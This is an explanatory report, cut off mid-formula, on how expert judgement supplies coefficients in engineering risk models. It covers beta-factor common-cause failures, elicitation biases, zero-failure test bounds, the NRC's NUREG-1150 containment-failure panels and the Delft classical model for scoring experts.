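# Expert-judged numbers in engineering risk analysis and the cost of checking them by simulation

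## What the numbers in a risk model are and how experts supply them

Engineering risk analysis means estimating how often a technical system will fail in a harmful way and how much harm will follow. Nuclear regulators, railways, oil companies and car makers use it to judge whether a design is safe enough and where extra spending would do the most good. Security analysts apply similar methods to attacks on computer networks, including attacks that use AI.

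The analyst usually works with a model that breaks an accident into smaller events. A fault tree starts with the accident and traces it back to its causes. For example, a tank overflows if the level sensor fails and the operator misses the rising gauge. An event tree starts with an event such as a burst pipe and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails, through to the possible outcomes. The analyst gives each smaller event a number, then combines the numbers using the rules of probability to get an estimate for the whole accident.

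Breaking accidents down in this way requires numbers that nobody has collected. Rosqvist (2003), in *On the use of expert judgement in the qualification of risk assessment*, says analysts turn to experts because many of the parameters concern specific events for which no data exist. An oil company can count how often its pumps break, but it has no data on how often an operator misreads a particular display during a kind of fire that has never happened, so it asks people who know about operators, displays and fires.

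### Four kinds of coefficient

A coefficient is any number that an analyst enters into a risk model. The simplest is a probability, such as a 0.001 chance that a valve fails to close on command. A multiplier adjusts another coefficient to suit the circumstances. For example, an analyst might start with a 0.001 chance that an operator makes an error in a routine task, then multiply it by 10 because the operator has very little time. A coverage value is a proportion, such as the 99% of dangerous faults that a self-test detects. The faults that the test misses matter more than those it detects, so a seemingly small error in the coverage value can be serious. If the true figure is 90% instead of 99%, the test misses ten times as many faults.

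Weights on a rating scale are further from anything observable. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist of 37 questions about how well a design guards against failures with a shared cause. One question is whether the signal cables of redundant channels run separately at all positions. Each answer earns points, and the total is used to estimate the share of failures that will strike several components together. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, object that there is no information on how the standard's writers arrived at the points. Only the final share can be tested, because the points for an individual answer, such as the one on separate cables, don't correspond to any event.

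The scale is also coarse. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) observe in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* that an engineer must usually improve several answers before the estimate changes. Govardhan Rao and her co-authors propose an alternative that adds 33 questions and a ceiling based on the company's safety culture. The ceiling is 10% for a strong culture, 20% for a moderate one and 30% for a poor one. The final estimate scales with the ceiling, so a single judgement about culture can triple the estimate.

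### Two channels and a shared cause

Designers often install two of the same component so that the system still works if one fails. Suppose a shutdown system has two channels, either of which can shut the system down alone, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

They are rarely independent. The same technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly, or sand in a pipe may wear out two identical valves at once. The most common way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which splits each channel's failures into a share β that comes from a common cause and disables both channels, and a remainder that strikes one channel alone. With β judged to be 5%, the chance that both fail is

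0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051.

That is about fifty times the figure for independent channels, and the common cause accounts for 98% of it. A third identical channel would barely help, because in this model the common cause disables that one too. The measured frequency of single-channel failures still matters, but the safety case for having two channels depends almost entirely on the 5% figure, which is a judgment.

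Hauge and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, checked such values against maintenance records. The petroleum industry's existing figures came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear plants. The team reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations, talked to operating staff and classified the failures as independent or shared-cause. For shutdown valves, they estimated 12% from the records, compared with 5% in the industry's 2013 data handbook. The new value was at least double the old one in all seven equipment groups. Using 12% in the example raises the chance of losing both channels to about 0.00012.

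The new values are rough too. The team found 54 dangerous failures of level transmitters that automatic checks had missed, and 13 of them came from three shared-cause events. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. A second recognised formula, which treats every event as if it affected exactly two components, gives 13%. For certain equipment, some installations had no shared-cause events while others had many.

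Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, makes the opposite complaint, that the IEC 61508 checklist often gives overly cautious estimates and so leads companies to pay for protection they don't need. Railways may well differ from oil platforms, but the checklist can't produce a value above 10% for a sensor or valve, and all seven values from the oil and gas records are higher. The checklist therefore doesn't seem too cautious, at least for that industry.

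### How an elicitation runs

Formal procedures for obtaining numbers from experts are called expert elicitation. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, cite psychological research showing that simply asking someone for a probability does not produce an accurate one. They separate three roles: a decision-maker who owns the problem, experts who supply the judgements, and an analyst who picks the experts, writes the questions and decides how to combine the answers. Keeping the roles apart lets outsiders see who contributed what, but it costs money, and Bedford and colleagues concede that it won't suit every project.

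The analyst begins by choosing people whose knowledge differs. For the β of a shutdown valve, these might be a designer, a maintenance engineer from another company and someone who investigates failures. The analyst then defines the quantity precisely enough that the question has a single answer. "How likely are common-cause failures?" is too vague, so the analyst might instead ask, "Of the next 100 dangerous failures of this valve type in North Sea service, how many will share a cause with the failure of another valve within three months?"

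The wording of a question alone can change the answer by a large factor. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) had four groups judge how deadly various illnesses are. The group that estimated deaths per 100,000 influenza cases gave an average of 393. Another group was told how many people had caught influenza and estimated how many of them died, and its answers came to 6 per 100,000. The actual figure was 1. Rosqvist's remedy is to ask experts about things they are used to observing. In one of his methods, experts state how many failures they expect in a period they choose, and the analyst derives the failure rate from that.

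The expert then gives a range as well as a best estimate, commonly as three percentiles. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile, an even chance that it is below the 50th, and a 5% chance that it is above the 95th. An engineer might answer 2%, 5% and 10% for β. Over many such questions, the true value should fall between the outer two percentiles nine times in ten. Analysts often ask for the outer values first, so that the expert doesn't settle on a middle figure and then add a little on either side.

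Many procedures include discussion, either directly or through a facilitator. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the experts never meet. Each answers privately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and everyone may revise. The rounds continue until the answers settle or time runs out. Anonymity keeps a senior figure from dominating, but the experts can't question one another directly. A later variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets them do so. The experts make private estimates, see everyone's anonymous figures, discuss why they differ, and then make second private estimates, which don't have to agree.

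Finally, the analyst combines the answers, and the choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.1 and another gives 0.001. The ordinary average is about 0.05, while the geometric average, which is a factor of ten from each estimate, is 0.01. The choice of average therefore changes the coefficient by a factor of about five. Some analysts weight every expert equally, while others weight experts by their scores on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not.

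### Where judgement goes wrong

The best-documented fault is overconfidence, meaning ranges so narrow that the truth falls outside them more often than the expert said it would. Slovic and colleagues summarise experiments in which people gave ranges meant to hold the truth 98% of the time. The truth fell outside those ranges 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%.

Leading experts can also give ranges that miss the true value. In a 1976 study that they also describe, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. Because all seven were judging the same embankment, this is closer to one miss than to seven separate ones, but a decision-maker would have been no better off consulting all seven than consulting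 one.

Warnings help only a little. In another experiment, the researchers gave people a 20-minute lecture on probability and urged them to state their odds carefully. When these people gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they were correct 83% of the time, compared with the 98% that such odds imply.

Anchoring occurs when an expert starts from an existing figure and adjusts it too little. An engineer looking at the handbook's 5% will probably not go as high as 12%, even if their field experience supports it. Psychologists have also proposed anchoring as an explanation for overconfidence: people start from a best guess and set the ends of the range too close to it.

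Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate how many die of various causes. People overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, and also misjudged particular causes in ways this pattern does not explain. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. In a risk model, the same tendency would make experts set the coefficient too high for last year's notorious failure and too low for slow corrosion.

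Motivational bias arises when an expert has an interest in the answer, as a manufacturer's engineer does when estimating how often the manufacturer's valve sticks. Analysts rarely exclude such an expert, because that person may also know the valve best. They prefer to record the interest and bring in another expert with a different interest.

### An experiment with missing branches

These biases all affect the numbers given to events that someone has thought to include. In a 1978 paper, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied what happens when the model leaves events out. They drew a fault tree of the reasons a car fails to start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". A group of 93 college students saw the full tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures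 belonged to each branch.

Two smaller groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the six main branches. People who saw the full tree had put 0.468 of all failures under starting, ignition, mischief and "all other problems" combined. People whose tree lacked the first three should have given "all other problems" about the same share if they noticed the gap. They gave it 0.140 and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average.

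| Who saw the cut-down tree | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share consistent with the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 0.140 | 0.468 |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 0.227 | 0.611 |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 0.215 | 0.441 |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics recovered about half of the proper share and the comparable students less than a third. But the mechanics' groups were small, with 13 judging the full tree. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject likewise showed less of the bias, but still showed some.

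The experiment compared estimates only with other people's judgement. Nobody counted real cars that wouldn't start, so it shows that estimates depend on the drawing but can't show which drawing produced the more accurate ones. Trust in the instructions could explain part of the effect. They described the branches on the page as "major deficiencies", which gave anyone who believed them some reason to think the remainder small. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested this explanation, credibility, as a rival to availability. The cause may not matter much to a working analyst. Engineers also trust the trees their colleagues draw, and a second study by the original team found that people who saw a cut-down tree also thought starting failures less likely overall.

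### Propagation, simulation and injected faults

Risk analysts commonly handle doubtful inputs by propagation, in which a computer draws each coefficient at random from its stated range, calculates the model's result, and repeats this thousands of times. If an expert puts β between 2% and 10% with 90% confidence, propagation through the two-channel example gives a 90% range of roughly 0.00002 to 0.0001 for the probability of losing both channels.

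That is useful, but it doesn't test the expert's estimate. If the true β is 12%, the true result lies outside the range, and a million more draws would only produce a smoother version of the same range. Validating the coefficient means comparing it with evidence that doesn't depend on the expert's judgement, as Hauge and colleagues did with maintenance records.

Carrying experts' uncertainty through a risk model takes so much work that it is easy to mistake for a check on their figures. *Uncertainty Analysis of Large Risk Assessment Models* (Cheng, 2009) presents a method for the Safety Risk Model of Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board, which consists of fault trees and event trees. Cheng had experts state how their uncertainties were related. If one unknown affects several inputs, they will all be too low or too high at once, and drawing them independently lets the errors cancel and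 makes the final range too narrow. Cheng then programmed two separate ways to calculate the result, one by formula and one by random draws, so that comparing them would expose mistakes in either. Their agreement is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but both use the same experts' figures and would agree just as well if those figures were wrong.

Whether a simulation can provide independent evidence depends on what the engineers simulate. Real operators in a replica control room can make errors that no expert foresaw. But a computer simulation of a reactor has its own coefficients, and if the same experts chose them, the check is partly circular.

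Fault injection is the most direct test of a coverage value. The engineer deliberately causes a fault, for example by flipping a bit in a computer's memory or cutting a sensor wire, and records whether the safety mechanism reacts. If it catches 970 of 1,000 injected faults, the estimated coverage is 97%, provided the injected faults resemble those that occur in service.

The injection test can't measure how often faults occur, because the engineer decided how often to inject them. The rate of dangerous undetected faults is the fault rate multiplied by the share that escapes detection. With 3% escaping and one fault per million hours, an undetected fault occurs about once in 33 million hours. With one fault per 100,000 hours, it occurs ten times as often, but the injection results would be the same. The fault rate has to come from field records or, again, from judgement.

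### What a run without failures proves

Often a test produces no failures at all. It would be wrong to conclude that the failure probability is zero, but the test does set an upper limit. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one trial succeeds is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have been a 5% fluke:

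(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the zero-failure bound, if n independent trials produce no failures, the probability of failure p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The approximation is good even for short runs. It gives 0.03 for 100 trials, where the exact limit is 0.0295, and 0.30 for 10 trials, where the exact limit is 0.26. The 95% means that the method sets a limit below the true value of p at most one time in 20. The probability that p is below the limit in a particular case may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what one believed about p before the trials.

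Engineers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support the figure of 0.001 for a single channel. To support 0.00005 for the pair, they need 60,000, which takes six weeks of nonstop testing at one trial a minute. The one-in-a-million figure for independent channels would require 3 million trials, or more than five years at the same rate. Longer formulas cover tests that do produce failures and help engineers choose a sample size in advance.

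The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Running the same deterministic simulation 3,000 times from the same starting point gives no more evidence than running it once. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then fix the cause, they have changed the system, and strictly speaking they must start the count again.

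## Containment failure in nuclear accidents: expert panels, then experiments and computer codes

Nobody can run the thousands of trials that the zero-failure bound requires when each trial is a reactor meltdown. Regulators still need to know how likely a meltdown is to break the containment, the thick steel or concrete building around the reactor. If the containment holds, most of the radioactive material stays inside.

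The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its first full set of such numbers, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. The analysts filled many gaps with their own judgement, and in 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis found that they had greatly understated their uncertainty. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* says the 1975 study also had no comprehensive uncertainty analysis. The NRC's successor study, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), covers five US plants and appeared in final form in 1990, after drafts in 1987 and 1989. Its organisers designed a new way of eliciting judgement in response to criticism of earlier practice.

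### How the panels worked

The NRC's appendix *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk* describes what the experts did. The organisers listed the uncertain physical quantities that might change the risk. They gave the most important ones to panels and set many of the others themselves. Six people judged how far the pressure in the containment would rise, and nine judged how much radioactive material would escape from the fuel and the building. Three judged whether hot gas would burst a pipe before the molten core got through the steel reactor vessel. The panellists came from national laboratories, engineering firms, the reactor maker Westinghouse and the NRC itself.

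Specialists in elicitation first taught the panellists to express their uncertainty as probabilities. The panellists then studied the available experiments and code results, and many ran calculations of their own. Each question described a narrow case. For the pressure rise, a case specified the pressure in the vessel, the share of the core that poured out, the size of the hole, the amount of unburnt metal in the melt, the water on the floor below and whether the sprays were running. A panellist gave a full probability distribution for each case, with written reasons.

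The analysts then averaged the distributions with equal weights, so a badly overconfident expert counted as much as a well-calibrated one. The Delft studies in the next section instead weighted experts by their scores on calibration questions.

### A steam explosion that breaks the containment

When molten fuel falls into water, it can break up so finely that the water flashes to steam all at once. In the accident that worried the NRC, melt collects on a crust inside the vessel, the crust gives way, and the melt drops into the water below. The explosion drives a slug of water and fuel upwards. The slug tears off the vessel's lid and fires it through the containment, which engineers call alpha-mode failure.

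A simple energy comparison can't rule out containment failure, because the fuel holds roughly 100,000 megajoules of heat and breaking the vessel or the containment takes on the order of 1,000. Experiments didn't settle the question either, because they typically used less than 40 pounds of melt, while a reactor could release up to 280,000 pounds, 7,000 times as much.

Galyean and Rempe (2005) say in *Accident Progression Analysis (P-300)*, a training course for the NRC, that the expert panel refused to address steam explosions because they were so controversial. The NRC drew instead on a review group of 13 specialists it had convened in 1984, plus the lead author of a study the group had reviewed. Analysts at Sandia National Laboratories turned the group's earlier findings into distributions, which the members then corrected. Twelve of the 14 experts gave probabilities, two of them jointly,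 so the NRC had 11 independent sets.

Most of the experts split the accident into stages and multiplied the probabilities. Their answers for the separate stages varied widely:

| Stage | Probabilities the experts gave |
|---|---|
| Enough melt pours into the water at once | from "low" up to 0.75–1 |
| Melt and water mix on a large scale | 0.01–0.3 |
| Something triggers the explosion | 1 |
| The lid breaks off with enough energy to pierce the containment | 0.01–1 |

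The highest answers multiply to 0.3, but no single expert gave all of them. For the whole chain, the experts' medians ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, apart from two experts who answered zero. Zero is hard to defend because it implies certainty about a process that the experts could not agree how to model. The combined distribution had a median of 4 in 100,000.

Risk calculations add up means, and the mean here is much higher than that median. The expert who said 1 in 100 adds about 1 in 1,100 to the mean of the eleven estimates, which is already more than 20 times the median. At the Surry plant in Virginia, the mean probability of early containment failure was below 0.01, and alpha-mode failure made up about half of it. The mean for alpha-mode failure must therefore have been a few in a thousand, and it came largely from the most pessimistic experts.

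Corradini (1988), the review group's vice-chairman, warned against treating such figures as measurements. In *Comments on "An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure"*, a response to a detailed analysis by Theofanous and co-workers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, he called their probability a "quantitative opinion". He argued that if engineers knew the starting conditions and understood the physics, the probability for a given accident would be close to 0 or 1, so a value in between mostly measures ignorance. Theofanous replied that he had no problem with the extra emphasis on subjectivity.

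Corradini's more damaging criticism was that the Santa Barbara analysis exaggerated the benefit of the bottom of the vessel bursting first and letting the pressure out. Without that release, the analysis gave a probability of containment failure 100 times higher. He added that nobody in the review group could assess the structural calculations critically. The group's expertise was in steam explosions, so its approval was least reliable for the part of the argument that changed the result most.

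For explosions outside the vessel, the NRC combined even more uneven evidence. At the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, melt could fall into deep water beneath the vessel and cause an explosion that knocked out the vessel's concrete support. The analysts put the chance of an explosion at 0.86, the share of medium-sized tests that had produced one. They had so little idea whether the support would collapse that they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives a mean of 0.5. Two structural experts then judged how likely the collapse was to break the surrounding wall, and their answers averaged 0.17. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.86 × 0.5 × 0.17 ≈ 0.07.

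### Molten core under high pressure

If the vessel is still under high pressure when its bottom fails, the gas inside can blow the melt out as a fine spray. The droplets heat the air and their metal burns, so the pressure in the containment jumps. According to an NRC research letter, analysts first identified this process, called direct containment heating, in a 1981 safety study of the Zion plant in Illinois.

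Whether the building survives depends on the pressure inside it and on its strength, and the NRC had experts judge both. Multiplying the chance of each possible pressure by the chance that the building fails at that pressure, then adding the results, gives the overall chance of failure. If the pressure is equally likely to be 5 or 9 bar, and the building fails 1% of the time at 5 bar and 60% of the time at 9 bar, the chance of failure is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.305. Nearly all of this comes from the higher pressure, so an error in the middle of the experts' range may matter much less than an error at the top.

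The panellists disagreed most at the upper end of their distributions. For Surry with its sprays running, their median estimates of the pressure rise spanned 2 to 4 bar, and the range widened to 8 bar at the upper end. Surry's designers had planned for about 3 bar above atmospheric pressure, but Galyean and Rempe put the building's likely failure pressure at nearly 9 bar. This margin is the main reason the experts' disagreement had little effect on the conclusion. With the sprays running, the averaged judgements gave the building at least about a 90% chance of surviving the median load in every case.

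Direct containment heating accounted for about 80% of Surry's average risk of early deaths in the 1987 draft and about 17% in the final version, although the panel's view of the pressures themselves had changed only modestly. The share fell mainly because another judgement had changed, about whether the vessel would still be under pressure when the melt broke through.

The worst case was a complete loss of electrical power, including power to the pumps that cool the reactor. In the draft, the vessel stayed at high pressure in about 66% of these accidents at Surry. In the final version, it lost some or all of its pressure in 97% of them, often because hot gas from the core had burst a large coolant pipe. The three-person panel gave that burst a mean probability of 0.72. In this model, a burst pipe helps because it vents the vessel before the melt can spray out.

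The NRC acknowledged that the conclusion depended heavily on code predictions that nobody had validated experimentally. The one real accident it could cite, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, fit the conclusion poorly because the pipes came nowhere near failing from heat, even though the core was badly damaged at elevated pressure.

### Experiments and the closing of the two questions

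Containment heating was difficult to test. When researchers forced melt into cavities full of water, they learned little, partly because the explosions tended to destroy their equipment. Early tests at Sandia's Surtsey facility showed that some of the ejected melt may not contribute to the heating, whereas the code calculations available to the panel had assumed that all of it would.

In the early 1990s, Sandia and Argonne National Laboratories blew molten thermite into one-tenth and one-fortieth scale models of the Zion containment. The rooms around the reactor trapped most of the melt before it reached the main volume of the building. These experiments are better evidence than an expert's estimate, but someone still has to judge how results at one-tenth scale apply to a real plant.

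The final calculation still relied on judgement, even with the experiments. In *The probability of containment failure by direct containment heating in Zion*, Pilch, Yan and Theofanous chose reasonable bounds to set distributions for three uncertain starting conditions, which were the mass of molten fuel, the share of the zirconium that had already oxidised, and the mass of molten steel. The codes and experiments then helped them work out what would follow from those conditions.

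Pilch, Allen and Klamerus extended the work to every Westinghouse plant with a similar type of containment in *Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for All Westinghouse Plants* (1996). They counted the problem as resolved if the probability of containment failure was below 0.1, and used a stricter limit of 0.01 for a first screening. A claim that the probability is below a threshold is much easier to defend than a best estimate. If the true value is 0.001, a calculated value of 0.005 is five times too high but leads to the same decision, because both values are below the limits.

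The question of alpha-mode failure ended with another panel. The NRC's *A reassessment of the potential for an alpha-mode containment failure* reports that 11 experts met in the mid-1990s to review two decades of research. Nine concluded that the matter was resolved from a risk perspective, meaning that the probability was very low and that more research was unlikely to change it appreciably. These experts had much better evidence than their predecessors, but their verdict was still a judgement, because nobody had tested this type of failure on a full-sized reactor vessel.

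Later analysts largely accepted that conclusion. In *A Reassessment of Low Probability Containment Failure Modes and Phenomena*, Brunett, Denning and Aldemir (2014) excluded alpha-mode failure from further consideration, but they still saw substantial uncertainty in the large accident codes' treatment of melt ejection at high pressure.

It took 15 years to get from the first description of direct containment heating to the 1996 report, and about 20 years to get from the Reactor Safety Study to the second review of steam explosions. Several laboratories built special facilities for this work.

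### How independent was the check?

An expert estimate and a code result that agree are two pieces of evidence only if they were reached independently. In NUREG-1150, the panellists had seen the code results before they answered, and some had helped to produce them. D. C. Williams of Sandia, for example, led the main set of calculations on containment heating and also sat on the panel for radioactive releases. A code run may match such a panel's estimate only because the panel relied on code results to make it.

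Later work on the vessel gives a better test, because it changed the answer. Three experts had judged that the melt would most likely escape through one of the small openings for instrument tubes in the bottom of the vessel. Laboratories then measured the strength of vessel steel at high temperature and broke one-fifth-scale vessels. According to Galyean and Rempe, the new evidence suggests that failures at the small openings are unlikely above about 20 bar, and that the vessel wall is more likely to tear.

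The experts erred on the unsafe side. A torn wall can leave a much larger hole, which lets the vessel empty faster, and code calculations had predicted substantially higher containment pressures in that case. Checking the panel only against the codes of the time might not have revealed the error, because those codes often assumed early failure at the small openings too.

The codes have also been wrong about the one vessel that anyone could inspect. At Three Mile Island, about 20 tonnes of melt reached the bottom of the vessel, and the vessel did not fail. The best available models predict that it should have. Researchers suspect that water seeped through cracks in the hardening melt and into a gap beside the wall, providing cooling that the codes left out. An expert who relied on those codes would have overestimated the danger for the same reason.

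Later calculations predict that a large pipe will burst before the core collapses, which agrees with the panel's probability of 0.72 in one case. They predict the same when the pump seals leak, but the experts had put the probability below 0.03 for those cases. The calculations use a formula for how hot metal stretches and breaks, with constants fitted to laboratory tests, so they provide some independent evidence. They also depend on uncertain estimates of how hot gas circulates. In a typical run, the pipe fails only about 15 minutes before the thin tubes in the steam generators would, and if the tubes failed first, radioactive gas could bypass the containment.

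A dispute over a newer reactor, the AP600, shows how much a conclusion can depend on a judged input. The reactor's designers planned to keep the melt inside the vessel by flooding the space around it. A Santa Barbara team used the same general method as the Zion analysis and concluded that this would work. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory, where Rempe worked, agreed as long as they assumed the same arrangement of melt in the vessel. When they cut the mass of the floating metal layer to a quarter, the chance of overheating the wall near that layer rose to 52%. For other arrangements, they found that the heat would exceed what the water could carry away. In 1998, the NRC's staff and its advisory committee decided that the case for keeping the melt inside was not conclusive.

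The Idaho team got around the dispute with little extra work by assuming that flooding always failed and that the containment then failed as well. This raised the calculated frequency of a large release about twentyfold, to 1.6 in 10 million per year, which was still about a sixth of the design goal. The regulator could therefore approve the reactor even if the disputed probability was wrong.

### SOARCA's simulations

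In 2007 the NRC began the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), and it published the first results in 2012. Analysts simulated selected accidents at Surry and at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, both of which NUREG-1150 had covered. World Nuclear News' *Low risk from major accident consequences* reports the draft's main finding as "essentially zero immediate deaths" and a risk of fatal cancer millions of times below the general risk.

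This is a large change from the earlier understanding, but it doesn't validate the panels' probabilities. The analysts studied a few selected accidents in detail, while NUREG-1150 had combined a wide range of accidents with the frequency of each. A simulation can show that a containment would last for hours in a particular accident, but calculating how often it would fail early also requires knowing how often each set of starting conditions occurs.

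The NRC's later uncertainty analyses propagated uncertainty from the inputs to the results, so they didn't test the inputs either. They shifted attention to other threats, such as burning hydrogen at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee and burst steam-generator tubes at Surry. MELCOR, the code behind the simulations, has thousands of parameters. Many describe the plant, like the length of a pipe, but experts set some of the others long ago to values that seemed reasonable.

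One of the inputs that mattered most was how often a safety valve fails. Valves are easier to test than meltdowns, but the tests are few and the conditions in an accident are harsh, so analysts have gone back to experts for this number too. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, cautions that experts are reluctant to depart from test results even when there are few of them. After 30 tests without a failure, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate is still about 10%, but an expert who anchors on the test record may give a much lower figure.

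### Validation without data on the outcome

Engineers have since worked on a way to judge whether an accident simulation is good enough for a risk model when its final output cannot be compared with real accidents. Their approach, Probabilistic Validation, was still under development in 2024. The analyst identifies the sources of uncertainty in the simulation, including its equations and inputs, and calculates their effect on the result. The simulation is acceptable if the total uncertainty is small enough for the decision at hand.

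That approach is sensible, and its decision-based standard resembles how the NRC closed the containment-heating question. In this report's terms, though, much of it is propagation. Tests of the individual parts can add independent evidence, but they can't reveal a mechanism that everyone has left out. A model of Three Mile Island that omitted the extra cooling could have produced a narrow range and met the standard, but still predicted a hole in the vessel, which in fact held.

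The method is better supported when researchers can run experiments on what they simulate. In *Uncertainty-Based Validation Methodology and Experimental Analysis*, Albati, Sakurahara and colleagues (2025) combined a related approach with experiments on how plant staff perform outside the control room during a fire. Researchers can watch people carry out a task many times, but they will never be able to watch a core melt that often.

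## Scoring experts against known answers: the Delft studies

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed the classical model in the late 1980s. It is the best-known method for weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions. He called it classical because it tests each expert the way classical statistics tests a hypothesis. Analysts have since applied it to volcanoes, food poisoning, melting ice sheets and information security.

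### A plume of radioactive material

In 1991, the NRC and the European Commission began a joint study of two new computer codes, MACCS from the US and COSYMA from Europe. The NUREG-1150 panels had judged how much radioactive material would escape from a damaged reactor. MACCS and COSYMA estimate what happens next, including where the wind carries the material, how much of it ends up in food and how many people fall ill. In earlier studies, the developers of such codes had set most of the uncertainty ranges. The two agencies wanted specialists in each subject to provide them instead.

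Goossens, Harper and colleagues (2000), in *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis*, describe the procedure. Selection committees chose 68 experts, and the project paid them. At a first meeting, each panel practised stating probabilities and helped to revise the questions. The experts then had 6 to 10 weeks to prepare. Most panels met again to explain their approaches without revealing any numbers. Two interviewers, one who knew probability and one who knew the subject, then interviewed each expert separately. For every question, the expert gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, with written reasons.

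The questions covered only quantities that someone could in principle measure. Both codes calculate the width of a plume as a × x^b, where x is the distance from the reactor and a and b are constants. An expert who doubts this formula can't sensibly estimate a and b, but can estimate how wide a plume will be 10 km downwind in given weather. The analysts then worked out values of a and b from such answers.

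A 1981 test in Idaho gave good reason to doubt the formulas. Gregory and Harper, of Sandia National Laboratories, write that researchers released a non-radioactive gas and compared the measured concentrations with the predictions of three models. Even the most sophisticated model couldn't reproduce the measurements accurately. For moderately stable weather, the plume widths that both codes calculated at 1, 3 and 10 km were below the panel's combined median, which means the experts thought the plume would probably be wider.

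Goossens and Cooke explain in *Expert judgement* that calibration questions can come from measurements of a plume's spread 1 km from its source, though measuring it at 50 km is practically impossible. The dispersion panel answered 23 calibration questions and 77 other questions.

### Statistical accuracy

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the percentiles are right, the expected shares of true values in these intervals, from lowest to highest, are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

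After N calibration questions, the analyst counts how many true values fell in each interval and divides by N to get the observed shares s. The relative entropy measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The result is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. For a well-calibrated expert, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for discrepancies of this kind. Statistical accuracy is the area under the curve beyond the value the expert got:

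C = P(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s, p)).

This is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, so a high score is good.

Suppose an expert answers ten calibration questions, and one true value falls below the 5th percentile, four fall in each middle interval and one falls above the 95th. Then

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444.

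Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 0.89, and the area beyond 0.89 is 0.83. Other results work out as follows:

| True values in each interval, lowest to highest | 2N × I(s, p) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

An expert whose 90% ranges contained every true value scores 0.55, less than one whose ranges missed two. Such ranges should miss about one true value in ten, so a perfect record is slight evidence that they are too wide. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that nobody can score above 0.83 with ten questions.

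The test is also lenient. Analysts often accept any score above 0.05, so an expert whose ranges miss four of ten true values, two on each side, still passes with a score of 0.10. A well-calibrated expert would miss four or more in only about one of every 80 ten-question tests.

### Information and weights

An expert could score well on statistical accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added a second score for how much an answer narrows things down. For each question, the analyst takes the interval that covers every expert's percentiles, and the true value if known, then extends it by 10% at both ends. One expert's percentiles cut this interval into four pieces, which take up shares r₁ to r₄ of its length. The information score for that question is

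p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

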